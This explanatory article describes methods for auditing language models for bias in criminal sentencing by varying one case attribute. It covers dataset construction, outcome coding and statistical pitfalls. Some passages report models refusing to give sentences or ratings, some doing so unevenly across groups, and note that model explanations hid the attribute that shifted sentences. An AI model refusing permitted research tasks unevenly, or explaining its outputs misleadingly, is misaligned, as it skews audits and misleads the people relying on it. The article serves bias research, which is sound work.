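# Auditing language models for bias in criminal sentencing by changing one case attribute at a time

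## What these audits test and where the method comes from

Researchers audit a language model (a program that generates text in reply to a written request) for sentencing bias by giving it the same criminal case more than once, changing one detail each time, and comparing the sentences it recommends. In an invented theft case, the defendant took a phone from a shop counter, confessed to the police and had no earlier convictions. When the file describes the defendant as male, the model recommends eight months in prison. When "male" is replaced with "female" and nothing else is changed, it recommends seven months. The one-month difference comes either from the changed word or from chance variation in the model's answers.

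An *attribute* is the feature that the researcher varies, here the defendant's gender. Its *values* are male and female, and each edited copy of the file is a *case variant*. An attribute is *extralegal* if the law holds that it should not affect the sentence for the offence in question. A defendant's occupation, for example, should not affect a sentence for shoplifting, but it may be legally relevant to a charge of accepting bribes. *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduced the JudiFair dataset to test 65 attributes under Chinese law. Because an attribute's legal relevance can depend on the offence, the study left out certain offences when testing certain attributes.

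One pair of files proves very little, so researchers repeat the exercise over hundreds of cases. They record the value of each variant with an *indicator variable*, which equals 1 if the variant has a given value (say, female) and 0 otherwise. The *contrast* between the two values is the average sentence for variants coded 1 minus the average for variants coded 0. Its *standard error* measures how much the contrast would typically vary if the researchers drew a new set of cases. Its *p-value* is the probability of a contrast at least this far from zero if the attribute made no difference on average. If the contrast is minus 0.5 months and its standard error is 0.2 months, the contrast lies 2.5 standard errors from zero and the p-value is about 0.01, so chance alone would seldom produce such a gap. The p-value does not measure how serious an injustice half a month is.

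### Why court records leave the question open

It may seem roundabout to edit case files when courts have sentenced millions of real men and women. A little notation shows the trouble with using their records. Write Y_i(a) for the sentence that case i would receive if the attribute had value a. The effect of gender in case i is then

Y_i(female) − Y_i(male).

Statisticians call the two terms potential outcomes. A court sentences each defendant once, so its records contain one of them and never the other. What a researcher can compute from the records is the average sentence of the women minus the average sentence of the men, and that gap has two parts:

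observed gap = [average Y_i(female) − average Y_i(male), both over the women's cases] + [average Y_i(male) over the women's cases − average Y_i(male) over the men's cases].

The first bracket is the effect of gender on the women whom the court sentenced. The second is the difference that would remain if the court treated everyone as a man, because women and men came to court for different offences or with different records. For example, if women receive 9 months on average and men 14, and the same women would have received 10 months had they been men, the observed gap of minus 5 months splits into minus 1 for gender and minus 4 for the mix of cases. Court records don't contain the 10-month figure, so a researcher would have to estimate it.

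Differences of the second kind are called *confounding*. Assigning gender to defendants at random would remove them, but that is impossible. Some courts do assign cases to judges at random, which helps reveal differences between judges but does not remove the differences between groups of defendants. Researchers instead use *controls*, with a statistical model that compares men and women who are similar in offence, criminal record, plea and whatever else the data contain. For a long time the standard advice was to control for as many legal factors as possible.

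In *Estimating Discrimination in Sentencing*, Pina-Sánchez, Hamilton and Tennant (2025) argue that this advice can hide the discrimination being studied. Their main example is remorse. A court may properly give a shorter sentence to a defendant who shows genuine remorse, so a study that ignores remorse may mistake a lawful reduction for favouritism. But the judge decides whether the remorse is genuine, and a prejudiced judge may believe it less readily from some defendants than from others. A study that compares only defendants with the same finding on remorse then leaves part of that prejudice out of its estimate. The same problem arises with premeditation and many other factors that depend on a judge's discretion. Economists have tended to leave such factors out and criminologists to include them, so on this account each group avoids one bias by accepting the other.

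The choice of controls affects some estimates much more than others. Pina-Sánchez and colleagues took 72,943 drug-trafficking cases from the US federal courts and first controlled only for facts outside the court's discretion, such as the type of drug and the defendant's age. Hispanic defendants then appeared to receive sentences 11% shorter than those of White defendants. After the researchers added five more controls, including the final offence level and pre-trial detention, Hispanic defendants' sentences appeared 5% longer. Across all 31 combinations of the five, 95% of the estimates fell between 18% shorter and 18% longer, so even the direction of the gap is uncertain. For Black defendants, the corresponding range was 4% to 12% longer. The researchers would interpret that as evidence of direct discrimination, assuming that Black defendants do not traffic larger quantities or cause bodily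 injury more often than comparable White defendants.

Their second dataset covers 2,116 shoplifting cases from magistrates' courts in England and Wales, and here the direction of the disparity stayed the same whichever controls were used. Men were between 26% and 37% more likely than women to receive a custodial sentence. Controlling for the number of previous convictions changed the estimate most, but that number involves discretion, since magistrates should include only the convictions they consider relevant. The data did not include the defendants' ethnicity or employment, or which court heard the case. A missing factor of this kind would have to raise the probability of custody by 84% and also be 84% more common among the men to fully account for the 26% figure, which the researchers think unlikely. Court records can therefore support a conclusion about discrimination, but only as a range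 of estimates that depends on assumptions about what the records omit.

With a language model in the judge's place, a researcher can collect Y_i(a) for every value a. Both averages then cover the same cases, so the second bracket in the formula above is zero by construction. The researcher also doesn't have to decide whether to control for remorse, because the passage about remorse is the same in every variant. However, if prejudice shaped that passage when a human court wrote it, the audit holds that prejudice fixed and does not measure it. Hu and colleagues send each variant as a separate query, so that the model produces each sentence without the other variants in its input.

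A model may return different answers to an identical request, even at a temperature of zero, which researchers use to keep randomness low. A difference within one pair may therefore be noise. Using many cases averages out most of this noise, and later analysis adds a separate intercept for each case to keep the comparison within variants of the same file.

### From job applications to case files

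Changing one signal and holding the rest fixed is a much older method than language models. Social scientists first applied it to employers. In one version, called an audit study, they sent pairs of actors, one White and one Black or Hispanic, to job interviews. They matched the actors in each pair on characteristics such as height, age and dress, and trained them to interview alike. Minority actors tended to do worse. But training cannot remove every difference between two people, and the actors knew the purpose of the study, which may have affected how they behaved.

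A *correspondence experiment* uses written applications instead of actors. Researchers in the United Kingdom were sending these to employers by 1970. In the best-known American example, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés. They randomly gave half the résumés names common among White Americans and the other half names common among African-Americans. To pick the names, they used Massachusetts birth certificates, then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively African-American in the birth records, because many respondents did not identify them as African-American names.

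Applicants with White-sounding names had to send about 10 résumés to get one call back, and applicants with African-American-sounding names about 15. Since chance alone decided which name went on which résumé, the difference in qualifications that troubles survey data could not explain the gap. What the gap measures is a little narrower than race, as Bertrand and Mullainathan themselves note. Strictly, it is the effect of how a name sounds, and a name might suggest social class as well. They checked this against the education of mothers who had chosen each name and found little relation to the callback rates. (Whether anyone can vary race by itself, as if by a switch, is a deeper dispute.)

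Even so, researchers could not see how most employers would have treated the same résumé under a different name. Different employers saw it under different names, so only the averages were comparable. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, could go further because their decision-maker was a model. They obtained the applications of 801 applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas school district and compared GPT-3.5's ratings of them by group. Black and Hispanic applicants received the top rating more often than White applicants, while White applicants met the next-lower cut-off more often, but either pattern might have reflected real differences in qualifications.

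The researchers made eight versions of every application, one for each combination of four races and two genders, by changing names, pronouns and other signs of identity. They also asked the models to state the race and gender of the synthetic applicants, and in most cases the answers matched the intended identity more than 90% of the time. They then compared versions of the same application, using men and White applicants as the reference categories, the groups against which the others are compared. Across eight models, women generally scored moderately higher than men, and Asian, Black and Hispanic applicants moderately higher than White ones.

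Those models date from 2023 and early 2024, so their scores don't show how current systems would behave. Gaebler and colleagues' conclusion that auditors should test a model separately for each use is less dated. They point to other studies that found disparities in the opposite direction. A result from hiring therefore gives little reason to expect the same result, or even a disparity in the same direction, when the model processes a criminal file.

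### Where courts use language models

Bertrand and Mullainathan observed real employers filling vacancies, but researchers running a sentencing audit set the task themselves, so it matters how closely that task resembles what courts do with language models. Most of the documented use is drafting and research. *How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2025) describes a fixed order of work in Shenzhen, in which the judge makes an initial decision, the model writes reasoning to support it, and the judge revises the text. The Shenzhen system now covers 85 procedures in civil, administrative and criminal litigation, according to the South China Morning Post's *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*, and courts in dozens more Chinese cities are to adopt it. South Korea's courts began piloting their own generative system in February 2026. It finds and summarises precedents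 and statutes, and its users remain responsible for checking the answers, as Choi Eun-sol (2026) reported in *AI to Assist Judges*.

Two California courts are testing a similar aid, which runs on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. According to CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026), it writes research memos and draft rulings, so far mainly in civil cases. The Los Angeles contract also allows its use on criminal motions to suppress evidence and motions for relief after conviction, neither of which involves proposing a prison term. A draft can still influence a decision, and one Los Angeles judge told CalMatters they feared that courts would "get stuck to that initial analysis". Shlomo Klapper, who founded the company behind the tool, acknowledges that it may be biased but argues that people can at least test it, which he considers an advantage over human judges.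 The company says it tests for bias but had published no results when the article appeared.

Tools that recommend or predict sentences also exist, though the available descriptions do not identify them as language models. Shanghai's "206" system helps prosecutors from pre-trial detention through sentencing recommendations. *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (2026) describes its core as a deep-learning search for similar cases. The AI Justice Atlas' *China* lists a separate sentencing prediction system called Xiao Baogong.

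South Korea has gone furthest in announcing plans. In December 2025, its Supreme Court adopted a roadmap whose tasks include improving the sentencing system and assessing reoffending risk, according to *Governing adjudication with AI* (Sungsoo Choi and Oh, 2026). The roadmap followed work by an advisory panel that August. MLex's *AI may be used to support trial sentencing, South Korea panel advises* (2025) reports that the panel favoured introducing AI gradually into criminal trials and sentencing, on condition that its fairness and reliability are verified first and that judges keep the final review.

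## Writing case variants that differ in one attribute

The South Korean panel proposed verifying that a model sentences fairly before courts use it. To do this, researchers need case files that differ in only one attribute. Real files make this difficult because a judgment may state the defendant's gender once and then imply it again through pronouns or the mention of a wife. Researchers must decide how many of these references to change, and must also be sure that the law treats the attribute as irrelevant to the offence.

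### How JudiFair builds its variants

Hu and colleagues started with 1,100 real judgments from LEEC, a collection of Chinese criminal judgments that law students annotated by hand. LEEC (Xue, Kong and colleagues, 2023) contains 15,831 judgments annotated for 159 features, such as whether the defendant confessed and where the defendant's household is registered. In 4,182 of the judgments, the annotators also marked the wording that supported each annotation.

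To change the court level, for example, the JudiFair team first had to find the passage that states it. A program searched the judgment for an exact match with the known wording. If it found none, a language model searched for a passage with the same meaning, and legal experts reviewed the result. The team could also infer some values from other information, and a court's name usually indicates its level.

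The team then wrote one sentence for each value, all in the same form. For court level, one sentence reads, in English translation, "Case is heard by primary people's court", and the other two replace "primary" with "intermediate" or "higher". Hu and colleagues call these trigger sentences. *Inserted sentence* is a plainer name, since for many attributes the original file contains nothing to replace. Each judgment produces three queries for court level, with the same instructions around the case in all three.

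Other inserted sentences, such as "Defendant is female" and "Judge has no savings", are just as short. Insertions about the crime itself are longer because the file usually describes the crime again later. For example, "The crime occurred in a rural area" comes with an instruction that "this one shall prevail" if the later description of the scene conflicts with it.

The attributes cover everyone in the courtroom and much of the procedure:

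| What the attributes describe | Attributes | Values | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant | 11 | 28 | gender, ethnicity, savings |
| Victim | 11 | 28 | age, religion, occupation |
| Crime | 3 | 8 | season, time of day, urban or rural location |
| Defender | 11 | 28 | education, nationality |
| Prosecutor | 8 | 21 | political background |
| Judge | 8 | 21 | sexual orientation, savings |
| Procedure | 13 | 27 | court level, online broadcast, length of the trial |
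| Total | 65 | 161 | |

A case variant can include the sentence "Defender is a farmer" because Chinese law lets relatives and certain other laypeople defend an accused person. Hu and colleagues did not vary the education of judges and prosecutors because the law sets minimum requirements for it.

The total of 161 is correct only if each of the five age attributes counts as two values, presumably the original age and a new one. The new age is more than ten years above or below the original. Hu and colleagues' full list of inserted sentences is slightly longer than the 161 values in their summary and includes a fourth court level, the Supreme People's Court, and an attribute for the victim's race.

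Hu and colleagues report 177,100 "unique case facts", which is exactly 1,100 judgments multiplied by 161 values. But they also removed some offences for some attributes after drawing the judgments, which should have lowered the total. For example, they removed offences by officials from six attributes that have 15 values between them, so a single bribery case among the 1,100 would remove 15 variants and leave 177,085. The reported figure is probably the size of the full grid before any exclusions, unless the team replaced every excluded case with another. If it is the size before exclusions, the sample for the defendant's occupation is smaller than the 3,300 variants in the full grid.

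### When the law makes an attribute relevant

The audit excludes a case only from tests of attributes that are legally relevant to it. For example, a bribery judgment is left out of the comparison between farmers, workers and unemployed people but is still used to compare summer and winter.

The largest group of exclusions concerns what Chinese lawyers call duty crimes, such as bribery, embezzlement and abuse of power, which state officials commit in the course of their work. Changing the defendant's occupation in such a case would remove the public office on which the charge depends, so a different sentence would not be evidence of bias. Hu and colleagues also exclude changes to the defendant's education in these cases. They exclude changes to the education and occupation of the victim and the defender too, though the legal reason for this is harder to see.

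Chinese criminal law has special rules for defendants who are under 18 or over 75, so the team removed those defendants from the test of the defendant's age. They also removed victims under 18 or over 60 from the test of the victim's age, because sentencing guidance permits a different penalty in those cases.

The rule must cover the new value as well as the original one. If the defendant is 40 in the judgment and 16 in the variant, the law on juveniles applies to the variant, and the model should change its answer. JudiFair avoids this by drawing new ages only from 18 to 74 for defendants and from 18 to 59 for victims.

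### Attributes that hint at how serious a case is

The rule works well when a statute names the attribute, but it helps less when the attribute matters only as evidence of something else that has legal weight.

Court level is the clearest example of an attribute that can imply other facts about a case. Hu and colleagues note that higher courts usually handle the more severe cases, so a model trained on judgments may have learned to expect longer sentences there. Whether this is a bias depends on how complete the case file is. A judge who has read everything about a theft learns nothing more about it from the name of the court, but someone who has read only a summary might reasonably suspect that it omits something serious.

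JudiFair's instructions include a rule that any sentencing factor the case does not mention, such as surrender or remorse, does not exist. A model that follows this rule has no reason to infer a hidden aggravating fact from the court level. It therefore seems fair to treat court level as extralegal in this test, although some variants describe trials that would hardly ever happen, such as a petty theft before a higher people's court.

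Pre-trial detention is harder to vary on its own. JudiFair includes it under compulsory measures, a broader attribute that covers restrictions on a suspect's freedom before trial. Officials may impose these measures because they think the suspect is dangerous or likely to flee, so the inserted sentence can convey an official's opinion of the defendant, which a model may treat as information about the crime. Pre-trial detention raised a similar difficulty as a control in the American court records that Pina-Sánchez and colleagues studied.

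What a defendant's wealth suggests can depend on the case. In one judgment that Xue and colleagues use to train their annotators, the defendants had compensated the victim's family and obtained its forgiveness, which the court treated as a reason for leniency. A defendant with "the saving of a million yuan" could afford to do the same, unlike a defendant with no savings. In a fraud case, though, the million might look like the proceeds. Hu and colleagues list no excluded offences for the defendant's wealth, so their comparison averages over cases in which savings might suggest different things.

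An auditor can reduce the ambiguity by stating in every variant the fact that the model might infer from the attribute. If each file says that the victim has already received full compensation, the defendant's savings no longer indicate an ability to pay it. However, this addition makes the file differ more from the original judgment. Alternatively, the auditor can keep the attribute without adding the fact, and report its results separately from those for attributes that could hardly be evidence of anything relevant, such as the judge's religion.

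### Templates, names, invented cases and rewriting

JudiFair keeps the length and disorder of real judgments, so another passage may contradict the edit. Other ways of building variants have different tradeoffs.

A template gives the tightest control over the text. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (Pan, Daly and colleagues, 2026) uses one to turn database records into short descriptions. Its criminal data come from COMPAS, a tool that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Each record becomes a few fixed sentences that give the defendant's age and race, the number of earlier juvenile and adult offences, and the degree of the current charge. To make a variant, a program changes the race field and fills in the same sentences again, so the two descriptions are "byte-identical" except for the word for race. In the paper's other datasets, where gender is the attribute,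 the pronouns change too. The COMPAS descriptions avoid gendered pronouns by using "they" throughout.

The profile is so short that nothing in it can contradict the edit. But it gives the degree of the charge and omits what the defendant did, and the model predicts whether the person will reoffend within two years instead of recommending a sentence length. The race label is also in the first sentence, where it is more prominent than it would be in a judgment several pages long. The label has only two values, White and Non-White, so opposite effects for two minority groups could cancel out. Pan and colleagues also removed the defendant's sex from the records to isolate race. This keeps the text constant, but the model may still assume a gender, and not necessarily the same one for both values of race.

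Using names is a subtler way to signal race than stating it directly. In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025) asked models for advice about named people in situations such as buying a used bicycle or making a job offer. They used names because when they stated race directly, GPT-4 often refused to answer or ignored the rest of the request. They also point out that a company can hide customers' race from its model but may have good reasons to leave the names in.

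They used surveys of how Americans perceive the race of names to choose the 40 first names on which respondents agreed most. They paired these with two surnames from census data, Washington for Black individuals and Becker for White ones, and dropped "Denzel Washington" because of the actor. The rest of each request stays fixed. However, a name may suggest more than race, as it could on Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumés. Using many names keeps one unusual name from driving the result, but it does not help if a whole group of names shares a second association.

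Salinas and colleagues connect this distinction between names and race to American law, which separates treating people differently because of race from applying a practice that burdens one race more without good justification. A difference between names fits the second description better, and whether it is justified depends on the use. An explicit sentence such as JudiFair's "Defendant is from an ethnic minority" leaves less doubt about what the researcher varied, but it may prompt the model to refuse or to behave more carefully than it would with an ordinary file. Changing names takes more work in a judgment than in a one-paragraph request, because the defendant's name may occur dozens of times and a brother or wife may share the surname.

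Researchers can invent a case instead of editing a real one. For *Analyzing LLM Sentencing Variability in Theft Indictments* (2025), Struniawski, Kozera and Konopka wrote a Polish indictment with the help of a legal practitioner. The defendant hides an item from a shop in a jacket pocket, walks past the checkouts and gets about 50 metres before security guards catch up. The file cites the article on theft, which carries three months to five years in prison, and includes a short opinion from a psychologist. It has blank fields for the personal details. The researchers varied the defendant's gender, the number of children from none to five, and the value of the item from 1,000 to 10,000 zlotys.

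An invented case lets the author specify facts that a real case file leaves open. Here the shop gets its property back undamaged, so the defendant's income has little bearing on whether the shop will recover its loss. The case and a court's sentence for it are also unlikely to be in the model's training data. But results from one shop theft may not extend to other thefts, let alone other offences.

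The Polish files also vary more than the three attributes. To test gender and number of children, the researchers used 50 different people, two genders and six family sizes, which gives 600 files for each model. They drew the names and some secondary details at random. If these details are unrelated to gender, they add noise but don't favour either gender on average. However, a single pair of files no longer isolates the attribute, and the comparison needs more cases to reach the same precision. Random details can also produce implausible files, such as a 19-year-old with five children. The product and its value have separate blank fields, so if a more expensive item is also a different kind of item, the researcher has changed two things.

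A researcher can also ask a language model to rewrite the whole file for a new value. Unlike inserting a single sentence, this could keep the file consistent, because the model can change "his wife" to "her husband" and adjust every pronoun. Hu and colleagues mention PANDA, a dataset of 98,583 text alterations that illustrates the goal with single sentences. The two sentences in each pair differ in the gender, ethnicity or age group of the people they describe but otherwise have the same meaning.

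A judgment gives the rewriting model many more chances to make unintended changes. It might shorten a description of an injury or replace "struck" with "hit", and it might do so more often for one value of the attribute than for another. Suppose it tends to soften the violence when it changes the defendant from a man to a woman. Even a perfectly fair sentencing model would then give women shorter sentences, because the crimes described are milder, and the audit would attribute the difference to gender. Rewriting both variants from the original would ensure that neither keeps the court's own wording, but the rewriting model could still soften the violence more in one than in the other. JudiFair uses a model only to locate a passage, which carries much less risk.

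### Checks before the first query

*JustEva* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit that lets non-specialists build new variants. It runs JudiFair's tests on a model the user chooses, requires no programming, and lets users add their own attributes. Users who add an attribute need to check its variants before paying for thousands of queries.

A text diff, which lists every difference between two files, can check a pair of variants in seconds. For two JudiFair variants, it should show one changed sentence, and any other difference is an error. It also puts the two inserted sentences side by side, which makes a mismatch easier to see. For example, "Defendant is Han Chinese" has a counterpart that refers to an ethnic minority without naming one, so the edit changes how specific the sentence is as well as the ethnicity.

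A diff cannot find words that should have changed but did not, so the builder has to search each variant for traces of the old value, such as a July date in a crime now set in winter, or the name of a primary court above a line that assigns the case to a higher one. According to the JustEva paper, JudiFair's variants preserve "all other facts", which is how such contradictions arise. Hu and colleagues tell the model which statement to use, but the conflicting one stays in the file and may still affect the sentence the model gives.

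About a third of the judgments in LEEC have several defendants, so "Defendant is female" may not make clear which of them it describes. More than half of the judgments (8,140 of 15,831) have no victim. If the 1,100 judgments in JudiFair have the same make-up, and the team did not filter them, about 15,800 variants, or about 9% of the dataset, describe a victim in a case that has none. The exclusions Hu and colleagues list for victims cover age and duty crimes, but not missing victims. In other cases the victim is a company, to which gender and religion don't apply.

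Next, before anyone has seen the results, a lawyer should decide for each offence which attributes may legally affect the sentence. In the abstract of their Polish study, Struniawski and colleagues list the value of the stolen item among the facts that should not affect a sentence under Polish law, but in their conclusion they call it legally relevant. A model that gives longer sentences for more expensive goods is therefore biased by the abstract's standard but doing what a court should do by the conclusion's. Settling the question in advance also removes the temptation to choose the reading that makes the results more interesting.

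Finally, the builder should ask whether a real file would mention the attribute. Chinese judgments often state the defendant's gender, though not always, and they typically leave out anyone's sexual orientation. Hu and colleagues deliberately included attributes that judgments leave out, to test for prejudices that court records cannot reveal. Most of JudiFair's 65 attributes are similar additions. The team counts 13 that come from LEEC and 51 that do not, which adds up to only 64. An effect of gender may carry over to real files, since they often state it. If the judge's savings have an effect, the model is responding to an irrelevant statement that courts have no reason to include. For attributes like this, it helps to add a variant that does not mention the attribute. Without one, the audit would miss a model that added two months whenever a file mentioned the judge's savings, whether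 none or a million yuan, because the sentences for the two values would not differ.

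## Turning the model's sentences into an outcome variable

A researcher has to ask the model for a sentence in each case variant and convert its reply into a number. Hu and colleagues give the model the same instructions with every variant, so the instructions alone cannot favour one value of an attribute. The instructions can still make a difference between values larger or smaller, and they determine which replies contain a number to analyse.

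### What the instructions ask for

JudiFair's query begins by telling the model to ignore its identity as an AI and act as "a judge proficient in Chinese law". The model must reply in JSON, a text format that programs can read, with named fields for the crime, the verdict, the type of sentence and its length in months. The instructions give the legal limits on fixed prison terms (fifteen years for one crime, twenty-five for several) and forbid explanations and warnings.

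Hu and colleagues had the model play a judge because earlier research had found that role-play improves answers to specialised questions. But a model in that role may not decide as a judge would. *Judge AI* (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had already decided in an experiment. Sympathy for the defendant influenced the judges but not GPT-4o, which followed precedent. No rewording of the prompt made it decide more like them.

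The rule that unmentioned sentencing factors do not exist should stop a model from assuming that women are more remorseful and giving them shorter sentences as a result. But a clerk who pastes a case file into a chatbot is unlikely to add such a rule, so the difference between men and women could be larger in ordinary use. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Fair for All?*, prompts that contained general legal principles reduced but did not remove the disparities between heterosexual and LGBTQ defendants. The measured bias therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically test other ways of prompting.

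The ban on explanations keeps replies short, which saves a lot of money with up to 177,100 variants per model. It may also make the answers worse. According to *The Format Tax* (2026), asking for structured output lowers the accuracy of most openly available models, though recent closed models seem to no longer have this problem. Letting a model reason freely before it fills in the fields recovers most of the loss. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) finds the largest losses in models with little spare capacity. Most of JudiFair's models are small or mid-sized and do not reason before answering, so they are probably affected.

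But lower accuracy need not mean more bias. A model allowed to reason might recognise that the judge's savings are irrelevant, or it might produce a legal-sounding justification for the same difference in sentences. Its explanations would not reliably reveal this. In the sexual-orientation study, no explanation explicitly mentioned the defendant's orientation, even though the sentences differed.

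The sample answer in the instructions, a conviction for intentional homicide with a term of 180 months, may also pull a model's sentences towards that number. Every variant contains the same sample, so it would not create a gap between men and women, but a strong pull towards 180 would shrink any existing gap. Hu and colleagues left out sample cases, partly because models given similar cases together may overlook the inserted sentence. They first tried the prompt on a few models, running each query three times for a total of 420, and judged it good enough to use.

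### Why the months are logged, and what that costs

The main outcome in JudiFair is ln(months + 1), the natural logarithm of the prison term in months plus one. The 1 is needed because zero has no logarithm. Prison terms are skewed, with most fairly short and a few very long. A 10% increase adds one month to a 10-month sentence and 15 months to a 150-month sentence, so in an average of plain months the second case counts fifteen times as much. On the log scale, both changes are about 0.09. Studies of human courts often log sentences for the same reason.

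That 1 makes little difference to a long sentence and a great deal to a short one:

| Change in the sentence | Increase in months | Increase in ln(months + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 months | 6 | 1.95 |
| 6 to 12 months | 6 | 0.62 |
| 60 to 66 months | 6 | 0.09 |
| 180 to 186 months | 6 | 0.03 |

The step from no prison to six months counts about twenty times as much as the step from 60 to 66 months. Nobody chose the figure of twenty, which comes from measuring sentences in months, though one might well think that going to prison at all matters more than six extra months after five years.

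*Logs with zeros?* (Chen and Roth, 2022) shows how seriously the choice of time unit can affect results when a researcher adds 1 to each sentence length before taking the log. In an audit of 100 invented theft cases, the male and female variants might both get 12 months in 90 cases, while in the other 10 the male variant gets 6 months and the female variant gets no prison. The average difference in ln(months + 1) is then minus 0.19, which a reader would normally take to mean that women's sentences are about 18% shorter. If the researcher records the same sentences in years, the apparent reduction is 4%, and in days it is 41%. The women's average sentence is 10.8 months and the men's is 11.4, so the actual reduction is 5%.

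Chen and Roth prove that the choice of units can produce an effect of any size whenever the treatment changes how often the outcome is zero. Replacing the 1 with another constant is equivalent to changing the units. They also re-analysed ten economics papers that used a similar transformation. In five of them, multiplying the outcome by 100, as when converting dollars to cents, more than doubled the estimated effect.

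Zeros may be less of a problem for JudiFair, which instructs the model to leave the length blank for an acquittal. A zero should therefore appear only when the model convicts without a prison term, perhaps imposing a fine instead. An audit of shoplifting cases would probably contain many more zeros.

One way around the problem is to analyse plain months, which are easy to understand, and accept that long sentences dominate the result. Another is Poisson regression, a method designed for counts, which estimates the ratio between the average sentences. In the theft example it gives the 5% reduction whatever the unit of time, although long sentences still affect the result more than short ones. A researcher can also use one statistical model for whether the defendant goes to prison and another for the length of the term.

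In most experiments the second half of that split is hard to estimate, because the researcher can't tell which people would have had a zero under the other condition. Chen and Roth therefore recommend calculating a range of possible effects or making further assumptions. An audit of a language model avoids this difficulty because it produces both sentences for every case. In the theft example, 10% of the cases change from prison to no prison, and the sentences are identical in the 90 cases where both variants lead to prison. Those two figures describe the result better than any single coefficient, provided the model's answers are reasonably repeatable.

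### Life terms, death sentences and acquittals

Some sentences have no length in months. JudiFair instructs the model to leave the field empty for life imprisonment, the death penalty and acquittals, and the main regression uses only fixed prison terms.

Suppose the model sentences the male variant of a murder case to life imprisonment and the female variant to 180 months. The life sentence has no value in months, so the two variants cannot be compared and the pair drops out. If the sentences had been 180 and 168 months, the pair would have stayed in. The regression would thus include a difference of one year but exclude a much larger one. The same happens at the lenient end of the scale when the model convicts one variant and acquits the other. If an attribute has three values and one variant has no number, only the other two can be compared.

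Hu and colleagues checked their results with a broader outcome. Following an earlier Chinese study, they coded life imprisonment as 400 months. They gave the same value to a suspended death sentence, which usually ends in imprisonment instead of execution, and coded an immediate death sentence as 600 months. They also converted lighter penalties, counting two months of public surveillance as one month in prison. They list no conversion for an acquittal.

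The check barely changed the overall number of significant results. At a temperature of zero, 15 models and 65 attributes give 975 combinations, of which 387 had a p-value below 0.1 in the main analysis and 378 under the broader outcome. The counts for some individual models changed proportionally more. Qwen2.5 7B went from 25 significant attributes to 28, and DeepSeek R1 32B from 22 to 18. The frequency of significant results evidently does not depend on leaving out the most severe sentences. But these counts could stay the same even if different attributes became significant, and they don't show whether a particular coefficient grew or shrank.

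The logarithm also limits how much the check could reveal. Moving from 180 months to life adds 0.80 to the outcome, and moving from life to immediate execution adds another 0.40. The total of 1.20 is less than the 1.95 added by moving from no prison to six months.

Using a threshold avoids having to convert a death sentence into months. The researcher can record whether each sentence is at least ten years in prison, counting life and death sentences as yes and acquittals as no. This keeps the murder pair in the data, though both variants would count as yes at ten years. A second threshold just above 180 months would separate them.

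JudiFair's JSON has no separate field for suspending a prison term, so even when the model gives a number, twelve months in prison and twelve months suspended may look identical in the data.

### Refusals and unusable answers

A model may also decline to give a sentence. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Sierra Liu (2026) ran each prompt until she had ten valid answers or had made 30 attempts, then averaged the valid answers. One prompt asked for a sentence for embezzlement and described the defendant as either a doctor or a receptionist. Claude Sonnet 4 never gave a valid answer to either version.

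Refusals are most harmful to an audit when they depend on the detail the researcher changed. Liu also asked models to rate an assault victim's moral character. DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave ratings when the victim had consented to intimacy and then withdrawn consent, but gave no valid rating when she had never consented. Liu therefore had no pair of scores to compare, although the changed detail had plainly affected the models' behaviour.

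Kashif (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, found a similar pattern with nationality. One of three models refused prompts about North Koreans at about twice the rate of prompts about Americans, and the usual practice of discarding refusals removed that disparity from the audit. Even with the refusals included, none of the seven scoring tools identified the disparity. One tool seemed to, but only because an entry in its list of offensive terms matched the "can" in "I can't".

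A sentencing audit should report the refusal rate for each value of the attribute as a separate result. Retrying until the model has given ten valid sentences hides this rate, because the final data contain ten sentences whether the model refused twenty times or never. The sexual-orientation study uses 3,236 valid outputs, and a reader interpreting them would want to know how many outputs were invalid for each group.

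When the average difference is small, losing even 5% of the pairs can leave its direction uncertain. Suppose 950 of 1,000 pairs have usable answers, and women's sentences in those pairs are half a month shorter on average. Under the deliberately pessimistic assumption that the difference in each of the 50 lost pairs could be up to two years in either direction, women's sentences across all 1,000 pairs could be anywhere from 1.7 months shorter to 0.7 months longer on average.

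Other answers are unusable because of their form. Software can force a model to produce valid JSON by blocking text that would break the format, but it can't check what the number means. If a model writes "3" for three years instead of converting to months as instructed, the program records three months. A term of 240 months for a single crime is easy to spot because it exceeds the limit in the instructions. As with the legal exclusions, the researcher should decide how to treat such answers before comparing the groups.

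### Temperature and repeated runs

A language model writes its answer in small pieces called tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word or some digits. At each step it gives every possible token i a score z_i. The temperature T controls how these scores become probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

Suppose that only "12" and "18" are plausible as the number of months, and that "12" has a score of 2 and "18" a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the model writes 12 about 73% of the time, and at 0.5, about 88%. At zero, it always picks the token with the highest score, which here is 12. Hu and colleagues used zero for their main analysis and also tested most of the models at 1.

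The variation that remains at temperature zero comes from rounding. When a computer adds the same numbers in a different order, the last digits of the result can change. A server usually processes several users' requests together in a batch. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the size of the batch can change the order of the additions, so an answer may depend on how many other people are using the service. The change is tiny, but if "12" and "18" have almost equal scores, it can change which one the model chooses, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes. The defendant's sentence then changes by six months for no reason connected with the case. A researcher should therefore send the variants in mixed order, so that the male ones don't all go out at a busy hour and the female ones at night.

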